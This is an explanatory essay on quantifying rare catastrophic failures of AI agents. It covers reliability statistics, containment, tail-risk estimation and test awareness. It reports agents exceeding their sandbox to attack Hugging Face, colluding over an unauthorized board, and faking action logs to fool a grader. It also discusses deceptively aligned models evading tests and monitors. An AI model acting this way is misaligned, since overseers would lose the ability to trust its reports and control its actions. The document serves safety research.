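Publishing the number of successes and failures for each prompt would settle many disputes about metrics. Readers could then calculate the mean, pass^k for any k up to the number of runs, or the share of prompts with mixed results. Princeton's original formula did not distinguish four successes in five runs from two in five, and nobody could recover that difference from the summary score. A chart of failure rates on a logarithmic scale would show a steady tenfold improvement as a straight line, whichever generation the chart starts with.

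Evaluators need more runs as models improve. An earlier AISI exercise compared two simulated networks using 122 runs across seven models, or about nine runs for each combination of model and network. Nine runs would miss a failure that occurs in 6.3% of runs more than half the time. AISI has since released optstop, an open-source tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

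Estimating the failure rate of each of the three generations at the start of this section to within about 25% (one standard error) takes roughly 150 runs for the first model, 1,600 for the second and 16,000 for the third. A tester who always used 200 runs would expect 20 failures from the first model and two from the second. The third would probably have none. If so, the test could not show any improvement in later generations.

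## How failure rates, use and severity combine in catastrophic-risk arguments

Even if a tester had enough runs and knew every failure probability exactly, it would still be unclear which summary of those probabilities matters for a catastrophe, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop and doing enormous, irreparable damage.

One common argument favours tail measures, which describe the rarest and worst failures, over the mean compliance rate. It has three premises:

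1. Some failures are irreversible.
2. A widely used model has a huge number of opportunities to fail in this way.
3. One such failure is enough for a catastrophe.

If all three are true, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one such failure over all the opportunities. A mean compliance rate is a poor guide to that chance because it counts a badly formatted reply and a catastrophe as one failure each. But each premise holds only for some uses of a model.

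### The required failure probability

Let c be the chance of a catastrophic failure on a single opportunity. Over N opportunities, the chance of at least one is never more than N · c, so to keep the total risk below a tolerated level R, it is enough that

c ≤ R / N.

For a billion opportunities and a tolerated risk of 1%, the limit is 0.01/10⁹, or 10⁻¹¹ per opportunity. A mean compliance rate of 99.99% corresponds to a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, which is ten million times this limit, but it doesn't show how many of those failures are catastrophic.

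Showing directly that c is below 10⁻¹¹ would take about 3 × 10¹¹ trials without a catastrophic failure, by the rule of three. At one cent per trial, the test would cost $3 billion, and the developer would have to repeat it for the next model. ChatGPT handles that many messages in about four months, at 2.5 billion a day, but if developers relied on real use, people would be exposed to the risk before the evidence was available.

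### Failures that people can correct

The first premise is false wherever people notice a failure and repair the damage in time. In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses this idea to define a low-stakes situation as one in which any small number of decisions matters very little. In such a situation, we care only about the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

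He also gives a formal version. Suppose a model makes T decisions, a single bad decision costs at most ρ, and developers need k decisions' worth of time before retraining takes effect. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that is fully aligned, to the order of

ρ · k · √T.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision on the order of ρk/√T, so it falls by a factor of ten when there are 100 times as many decisions. Christiano argues that developers could reach this goal by continually retraining on the decisions that come up, provided they have a good way of scoring them. The guarantee holds for a simpler class of models than neural networks. He expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not claim a proof.

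The bound is useful only if ρ · k, the most damage the model can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could destroy everything, ρ equals the total at stake, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it. Good average behaviour isn't enough in such a high-stakes setting.

The stakes depend on both the model and its surroundings. Deleting a company's database might put the company out of business, but it is only a nuisance if there is a recent backup. A developer can lower ρ by giving an agent fewer permissions, and lower k by checking its work and retraining it more often.

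Irreversible failures aren't necessarily high-stakes either. Nobody can unsend an email, but 1,000 slightly embarrassing emails cause 1,000 small losses, and a mean failure rate predicts their total well. The first premise therefore has to be about failures that are both irreversible and very severe.

Christiano warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even if every large change takes thousands of small steps, the situation can deteriorate if people don't understand what the AI systems are doing, because they could reverse each step but don't realize that they should. Average behaviour is still the right thing to measure, but a compliance rate would miss the problem if the judge couldn't recognize the bad steps.

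### What counts as an opportunity

ChatGPT processes a billion messages in less than ten hours. Most of them, such as requests for recipes, give the model no chance to cause a catastrophe, so the number of opportunities is much smaller than the number of messages.

Safety engineers choose the unit for a failure rate according to how the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest measuring failures over time for a system that continuously controls a dangerous process. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor, they suggest the probability of failure on demand. An order to stop an AI model is a demand in this sense. If operators give 10,000 stop orders in situations where disobedience would be catastrophic, and tolerate a total risk of 1%, the model may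 disobey at most one order in a million, which takes about three million trials to show.

Counting only the messages that offer an opportunity for catastrophe reduces the number of trials needed but doesn't change the risk. Suppose only one message in a million offers an opportunity. A billion messages then contain 1,000 opportunities, but the chance of a catastrophe per opportunity is a million times the chance per message, so N · c is unchanged. The limit is now 10⁻⁵ per opportunity, which takes 300,000 trials to show. However, the tester has to know in advance which situations are dangerous and reproduce them convincingly.

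### Whether one failure is enough

The third premise is plausible for an agent that copies itself to computers outside anyone's control. It is false if a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together, for example if an agent disobeys, a monitor misses it and the attempt to recover fails.

Where a single failure could cause a catastrophe, many different kinds of failure may be able to do so. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, gives the example of a terrorist who becomes a data labeller and poisons the training data. He considers this unlikely but guesses that about 100 other scenarios are equally plausible. If each of 100 scenarios independently had a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 9.5%. A developer who tolerates a total risk of 1% and divides it equally among 100 kinds of failure can therefore allow each kind only 0.01%. Over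 a billion opportunities, that limits each kind to a failure rate of 10⁻¹³ per opportunity.

The formula N · c also assumes that opportunities arise independently of the model's weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 strategies would cause a catastrophe, and developers block 990 of them. This cuts the risk by 99% if strategies are tried at random, but may hardly reduce it if an attacker, or the model itself, is searching for one that works.

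Shlegeris argues that researchers often confuse these two cases. An AI system that is trying to get past its overseers will look for gaps in their oversight, so it matters whether any gap exists. Training isn't a search for dangerous systems, so the risk of it producing one depends on how common they are among the systems it could produce. Both cases can appear in one risk estimate. If training has a 1% chance of producing a model that would look for a way to cause a catastrophe and eventually find one, the risk is about 1% whether the model gets 1,000 opportunities or a billion.

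People also assume the worst case for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. Developers can likewise design for the worst case, but their assumption isn't evidence about c.

### Averaging harm instead of compliance

A concern with catastrophes doesn't require giving up averages. Expected harm is an average too, but it weights each failure by its severity:

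expected harm = N · Σ qⱼ · sⱼ,

where qⱼ is the probability of failure type j in a single use and sⱼ is the harm it does.

Suppose model C fails once in 100 uses and each failure costs $1, while model D fails once in 10,000 uses and each failure costs $1,000. Model D has the higher compliance rate, 99.99% compared with 99%, but its expected harm is 10 cents per use, ten times that of model C. Averaging ranks the models wrongly here only if we average compliance and leave out severity.

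The safety score used by Rabanser and colleagues has this form:

safety = 1 − P(violation) · E[severity | violation].

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. The worst possible violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, so the score can't reflect how much worse a catastrophe would be. The researchers treat severe violations as a hard constraint that can't be traded off against other qualities.

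A realistic severity scale can make the requirement stricter than the 1% tolerance did. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and its probability is 10⁻¹¹ per use, the expected harm is $100 per use. Few uses of a chatbot are worth $100, so the risk would be unacceptable on purely financial grounds even though it falls within the 1% limit. This result depends on the severity figure, and people disagree about how to put a price on many deaths.

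Expected harm is also the same whether a billion uses cost $1 each or one of them costs $1 billion. An insurer with enough capital might be indifferent between the two, but the single large loss would bankrupt a small company, and a society can't insure itself against its own destruction.

### Quantiles and conditional value-at-risk

Financial risk managers describe such large losses with two measures. The quantile at level β, also called value-at-risk, is the smallest level of harm such that at least a share β of outcomes are at or below it. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average harm in the worst share 1 − β of outcomes.

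Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times. It does no harm in 950 runs, 1 unit of harm in 40 runs, 10 units in nine runs, and 1,000 units in one run. The mean harm is 1.13 units per run.

| Level | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 22.6 |
| 99% | 1 | 109 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 |

At the 99% level, 990 runs caused at most 1 unit of harm, so the quantile is 1. The other ten runs caused 9 × 10 + 1,000 = 1,090 units in total, so the CVaR, which is their average, is 109.

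If the worst run had done a million units of harm instead of 1,000, every quantile in the table would stay the same, but the CVaR at 99% would rise to 100,009. A quantile marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how bad the harm is beyond that point, so CVaR is the better measure for severe failures.

Zollo and colleagues (2024) applied risk-sensitive measures to language models. Eshra and colleagues object that evaluating a model directly on a fixed set of prompts, as that work does, gives little information about rare, severe failures. Their splitting method can estimate the probability that an output reaches each of several severity levels, which shows how quickly the probability falls as failures get worse.

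CVaR can't account for a failure that never occurred in the test. Even if we know the exact probabilities, a catastrophe may be hard to see in the CVaR when we calculate it for single runs. When harm is never negative, the CVaR at 99% is at most 100 times the mean. A catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and severity S adds 10⁻¹¹ · S to the mean harm per run and at most 10⁻⁹ · S to the CVaR.

The result is very different if each outcome is the total harm from a deployment of a billion runs. That deployment has about a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the worst 1% of outcomes are essentially the catastrophes, and the CVaR at 99% is at least roughly S. This deployment-level CVaR is the relevant measure for arguments about catastrophic risk. A tester can run an AI model thousands of times but can't observe thousands of complete deployments, so the estimate has to come from a mathematical model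 of how the risks add up.

### What safety engineers can show by testing

Engineers faced similar requirements long before language models. For some equipment in civil aircraft, the limit is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft roughly a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They don't consider the requirement excessive, because an aircraft has many such systems, but they doubt that anyone can show that complex software meets it.

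In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how long it would take to observe a rare failure in testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Observing one failure would therefore take, on average, more than a million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

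They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same mission requirement falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in real use, and to 16 days for one that receives one input a month. This may be more relevant to AI than to aircraft, since developers can run many copies of a model at once and some dangerous decisions come up rarely. But testing how an agent responds to a stop order may take many steps, and each test needs a realistic situation.

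Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years on average. Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns at far more modest levels of reliability. For a command-and-control system, increasing the total test time almost twelvefold raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Frequent faults turn up first, so later fixes remove rarer ones and improve reliability less.

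A long record without failures is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini show that if we start with no relevant knowledge and a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is thus an even chance of another 1,000 without one. If we apply the formula to uses of a model instead of hours, a billion uses without a catastrophe would justify only even odds of getting through the next billion. For a 99% chance, we would need 99 billion uses without a catastrophe. Someone could reasonably be more confident, but only on the basis of other knowledge of the system.

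A developer's past success is one possible source of evidence about a new system's reliability. Suppose we know nothing about a development method except that all n systems built with it have met their reliability target. The probability that the next one will also meet its target is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this figure optimistic because the next system may differ from the earlier ones in an important way. This is a serious concern for a new generation of AI models.

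Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still stood by their basic message. Cheaper computers had made far more testing possible, but this shifted doubts to the test setup and the judge of its results, and more trials can't correct mistakes in either.

They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though other writers had attributed figures such as 10⁻⁴ to them. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence can be collected about it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is somewhat more optimistic. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

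### How containment changes the requirement

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Under guidance for the British nuclear industry at the time, engineers could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. If a plant needed greater reliability, engineers had to add separate safety mechanisms. Zhao applies the same principle to language models, arguing that when a model is one component of a system, its required reliability depends on the safeguards and recovery procedures around it.

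Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers, favour resilience and layered defences for AI in general. They think society shouldn't rely on models never failing, because other barriers can keep most failures from becoming disasters. This view is compatible with the Princeton study, which treats severe violations as a hard constraint, because an agent's safety score doesn't include the barriers that others might put around it.

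To include containment in the calculation, let q be the probability of a dangerous failure and r the probability that such a failure escapes containment and becomes a catastrophe. Then c = q · r, and the requirement becomes

q ≤ R / (N · r).

With a billion opportunities and a tolerated risk of 1%, this gives:

| Chance that a failure escapes | Highest acceptable q | Failure-free trials needed | Expected failures at that q |
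|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻² | 300 | 10 million |

If every failure escapes containment, ordinary tests can't show that a model is good enough. If one in a million escapes, a large test can show it, and if one in a billion does, a compliance rate of 99% on dangerous opportunities is enough. Two people can therefore agree on every measured compliance rate and still disagree completely about the risk, because they disagree about whether people could contain and repair a failure. This disagreement accounts for much of the dispute between average-case and worst-case measures.

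Containment also lets developers learn from failures. In the third row, they can expect thousands of contained failures to study and use for retraining, as in Christiano's low-stakes setting, whereas in the first row the first failure they see is the catastrophe.

However, to support a claim that r is one in a million, testers would have to cause about three million dangerous failures on purpose and see containment hold every time. They can test each barrier separately and multiply the failure rates only if the barriers fail independently. In that case, two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times would both fail once in a million times.

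Butler and Finelli show how much an estimate of a system's failure rate can depend on assuming that failures are independent. They consider a system that runs three versions of a program and takes a majority vote on each output, so it fails only if at least two versions are wrong at the same time. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour with 3,600 runs is about 10⁻⁸. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

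Testing can disprove that failures are independent but can't confirm it at the low failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of hundreds. Someone could make the same mistake about a model and its monitor, especially if they have similar weaknesses.

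The escape probability is also an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose containment stops every accidental failure, but one failure in 1,000 is a deliberate attempt to escape, and these attempts always succeed. Then r is one in 1,000, and the highest acceptable failure probability drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. A long record of contained accidents might not reveal this risk. Even if developers saw 10,000 dangerous failures without an escape, the rule of three would give an upper bound on r of about three in 10,000, and that bound would apply only to failures like the ones they had seen.

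## Why measured failure rates may miss the dangerous failures

The calculations in the last section assume that a tester has measured the right probability. Suppose a developer has shown that an agent causes a catastrophe in fewer than one task in 10¹¹, and then gives the agent a new tool. If the agent uses the tool in one task in 10,000, and 1% of those uses end in catastrophe, it now causes a catastrophe in about one task in a million. That is 100,000 times the old limit, although the agent behaves exactly as before on every task in the test.

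Even when conditions stay the same, a measured failure rate can mislead if copies of a model fail together or if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

### New tools and new situations

A failure rate can also rise when neither the model nor its tools change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one test prompt in a million suggests that date, the measured failure rate is at most one in a million. In 2032, the model could detect the date in most conversations.

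Tests built from past conversations share this weakness. Williams and colleagues warn that their good forecasts across the GPT-5 releases are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling, but acknowledge that this wouldn't help if old prompts never elicit the new ability.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes testing on a deliberately broader distribution. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. A second program, the catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. The tester wants to know

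P(detector outputs 1), for inputs drawn from a distribution D.

The input distribution D can be the procedure a red team uses to write attacks. Even if the team has never found a catastrophic input, its procedure may have a small chance of producing one, and the tester tries to estimate that chance. The tester can broaden D by adding noise to training inputs or having other AI systems rewrite them. ARC wants D to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive in deployment.

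A wide distribution makes the required estimate much smaller. Suppose D gives every input at least 1/K of the weight it will have in deployment. Each input adds its weight times its failure probability to the total, so

failure probability in deployment ≤ K × failure probability under D.

If K is a million and the failure probability in deployment must be at most 10⁻¹¹, the tester has to show that it is at most 10⁻¹⁷ under D. K can be far larger. For example, a uniform distribution over 100-token prompts, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, includes every such prompt but gives each one a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Most of the catastrophic inputs in it would also be unrealistic.

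Some failures are too rare to measure by sampling, so some researchers want to calculate their probability from the model's internal activations. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 separate respects, and the internal feature behind each one is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and the tester can calculate it without seeing one.

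One important target for detection is a deceptively aligned model, which hides harmful goals during training and testing. Such a model would probably mistake a test for real use now and then and act on those goals. If it did so on one in a trillion inputs, a red team would almost certainly miss it. A harmless model would be far less likely still to produce a plan for a doomsday device by accident, because such plans are complex. An estimate of the probability of such an output therefore doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it distinguishes the two models.

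The proposal has serious obstacles, most of which the Alignment Research Center acknowledges. Nobody knows how to build the detector. The default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each of the stronger model's actions, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. This can work even if the weaker model rarely catches a catastrophic action. But if it has no chance of catching some catastrophic actions, and the stronger model can tell which ones, a deceptive stronger model would look harmless.

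The estimation method can also be wrong because it models the network one layer at a time and can miss how layers are related. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. They always do, but the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. Accurate estimates for arbitrary functions are probably out of reach for any method, because the problem is at least NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The researchers hope to do well enough by using all the information that training used to shape the model.

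The center's approach had not beaten importance sampling in the experiments the center had done by then, and it didn't in Wu and Hilton's tests on tiny models either. A deceptive model might also wait for an input that it can foresee but the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve.

A developer with a working detector could instead run it on every action. The proposal assumes that this would cost too much, and adds that blocking an action in an emergency could be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative. Where developers can afford monitoring, it is probably the best way to handle changing conditions, because it covers the tasks and tools people actually use, including new ones.

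Monitoring can't prevent an irreversible failure that happens before anyone reacts, and people may react slowly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't link the attack to its own agents until several days after it ended.

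METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all major AI companies. Companies could use such a log to see which known failures are becoming more common, but it can't include failures that nobody noticed.

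### Copies that fail together

Developers often run many copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 copies each perform one task a day, and each fails 0.1% of the time. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether or not the copies fail independently. The rest of the distribution can be very different:

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
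| Standard deviation | 1 | 10 | 32 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Usual number when any occur | 1 or 2 | about 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, an unusual condition occurs on 1% of days, and on those days each copy has a 10% chance of failing. With perfect correlation, either all the copies fail or none do.

If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, the variance of the number of failures among n copies is

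n · q(1 − q) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance eleven times as large as it would be if the copies failed independently. In the shared-trigger example, the correlation is about 0.1 and the variance is 100 times as large. A one-day test of all 1,000 copies would find no failure 99% of the time. The tester would have 1,000 successful runs but would have learned little about the failure rate, because all the runs took place under the same conditions.

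Whether correlation makes a catastrophe more likely depends on how many copies must fail at once to cause one. If one failure is enough, the daily risk is 63% when failures are independent and 0.1% when they are perfectly correlated. If the developer's staff can contain up to nine failures at once, independent failures will almost never overwhelm them, but perfectly correlated failures will do so on one day in 1,000. Containment that works well for isolated failures may therefore be useless when many copies fail together.

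The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence against assuming that agents fail independently. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and intended each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

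The 700 agents were 58% of those on the board, but this isn't the model's failure rate, because the investigators selected only agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% took part. If each agent had joined independently with that probability, we would expect about 19 participants among the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Instead, more than 90% of the 533 joined.

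The board doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference, because the agents that found it had usually already been looking for ways to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, which gave them a common reason to cheat. Xakep reports OpenAI's finding that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks accounted for 93% of the discussion, and the company's models had never solved any of those 198 before. About 95% of the agents in the attack were also copies of one internal research model, so they probably shared many of the same tendencies.

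Communication between the agents then strengthened the correlation. One agent handed out so much work that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments from it, directly or through others. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds joined within hours. The problem also came back after a partial repair. According to Xakep, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had restored their board by the next day.

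We can't use the incident to estimate how strongly failures are correlated in ordinary products, because most of the agents came from a model OpenAI didn't intend to release, OpenAI had switched off safeguards against dangerous cyber activity, and the task was to exploit software. Still, it shows that agents can influence each other even when a developer has designed a test to keep them apart.

A developer can limit the damage from correlated failures by releasing a model in stages. If failures are perfectly correlated, a failure shows up just as soon with ten copies as with 1,000, and does a hundredth of the damage. But each stage has to last long enough for the failure's trigger to occur. A trigger that occurs on 1% of days has only a 7% chance of appearing in a week, and it takes about 300 days to reach a 95% chance.

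Stages with few agents also miss failures that require many agents. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the board achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Probably none of this would have happened in an early stage with ten agents.

Correlated failures can also affect the systems used to detect failures. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second copy review the case, and that copy suggested the first might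 have overstated the problem.

The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the agents helping with this investigation but thinks that will probably change. Using a different model as the monitor should reduce this risk, unless the two models have similar weaknesses.

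### Models that recognize tests

A model's ability to recognize tests could make its measured failure rate much lower than its failure rate in real use. For example, a hypothetical model might never fail when it recognizes a test and fail once in 1,000 runs otherwise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, recognized 99.99% of conversations from a set of scheming tests, which check whether a model secretly pursues goals of its own. If the hypothetical model recognized them equally well, its measured failure rate would be one in ten million. In real conversations, few of which look like tests, it would fail about 0.095% of the time, or 9,500 times as often.

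This example is hypothetical, because recognizing a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted and acting on it. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of awareness in the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the tasks. They measured how often the model mentioned being in an alignment test and how often it engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work.

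| Source of the conversations | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench | 0% | 29.1% |

Reward-hacking tests check whether a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, and SWE-Bench is a public test of programming.

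These results are good evidence that traditional tests prompt a kind of reasoning that is rare in real use, but weaker evidence that this reasoning changes what the model does. Another model judged that awareness and metagaming affected decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployment, though it based this on written reasoning rather than an experiment. Models may also recognize tests without mentioning it, so the true rate of awareness in the scheming tests could be anywhere above 26.8%.

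Agents don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew that an automated program would score their work, and much of their misconduct was meant to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% had faked some entries, although all the fakes they found were small trials. Test results can therefore exaggerate some failures and hide others.

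The records show agents acting strategically to get a better score, but they don't show a model hiding long-term goals from people. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Mother Jones reports that Cotra nevertheless considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

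More realistic tests are the most direct remedy. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognized tests mostly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, which testers can remove. Simulated deployment already scores close to real use on all three measures of awareness. It may become less effective with newer models, since Astra seemed to suspect a test more often than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks.

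Realistic conversations rarely give a model an opportunity to do something catastrophic, so even a large simulation may contain very few. Testers can add more, but an unusually good opportunity to cause harm may signal to the model that it is being tested.

Even a test that looks exactly like real use wouldn't catch a model that misbehaves at random. The Alignment Research Center points out that such a model could act catastrophically with a probability too low to show up in training but high enough to matter in deployment.

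Evidence from inside the model could help because it doesn't require the model to misbehave during the test. The easiest such evidence to check is the model's written reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote openly about cheating even while they tried to falsify the records of their actions. Williams and colleagues think written reasoning is generally still revealing, but warn that future models may reason less clearly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

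ARC is interested in activations partly because they might reveal intentions that a model doesn't write down. So far, ARC has tested its estimates only on tiny models and very simple outputs, while the failures that worry its researchers involve long plans and actions in the outside world. Even with activations, a deceptive model could get the same estimate as a harmless one if the detector can't recognize the harmful action or the test distribution leaves out the situation in which the model would take it.
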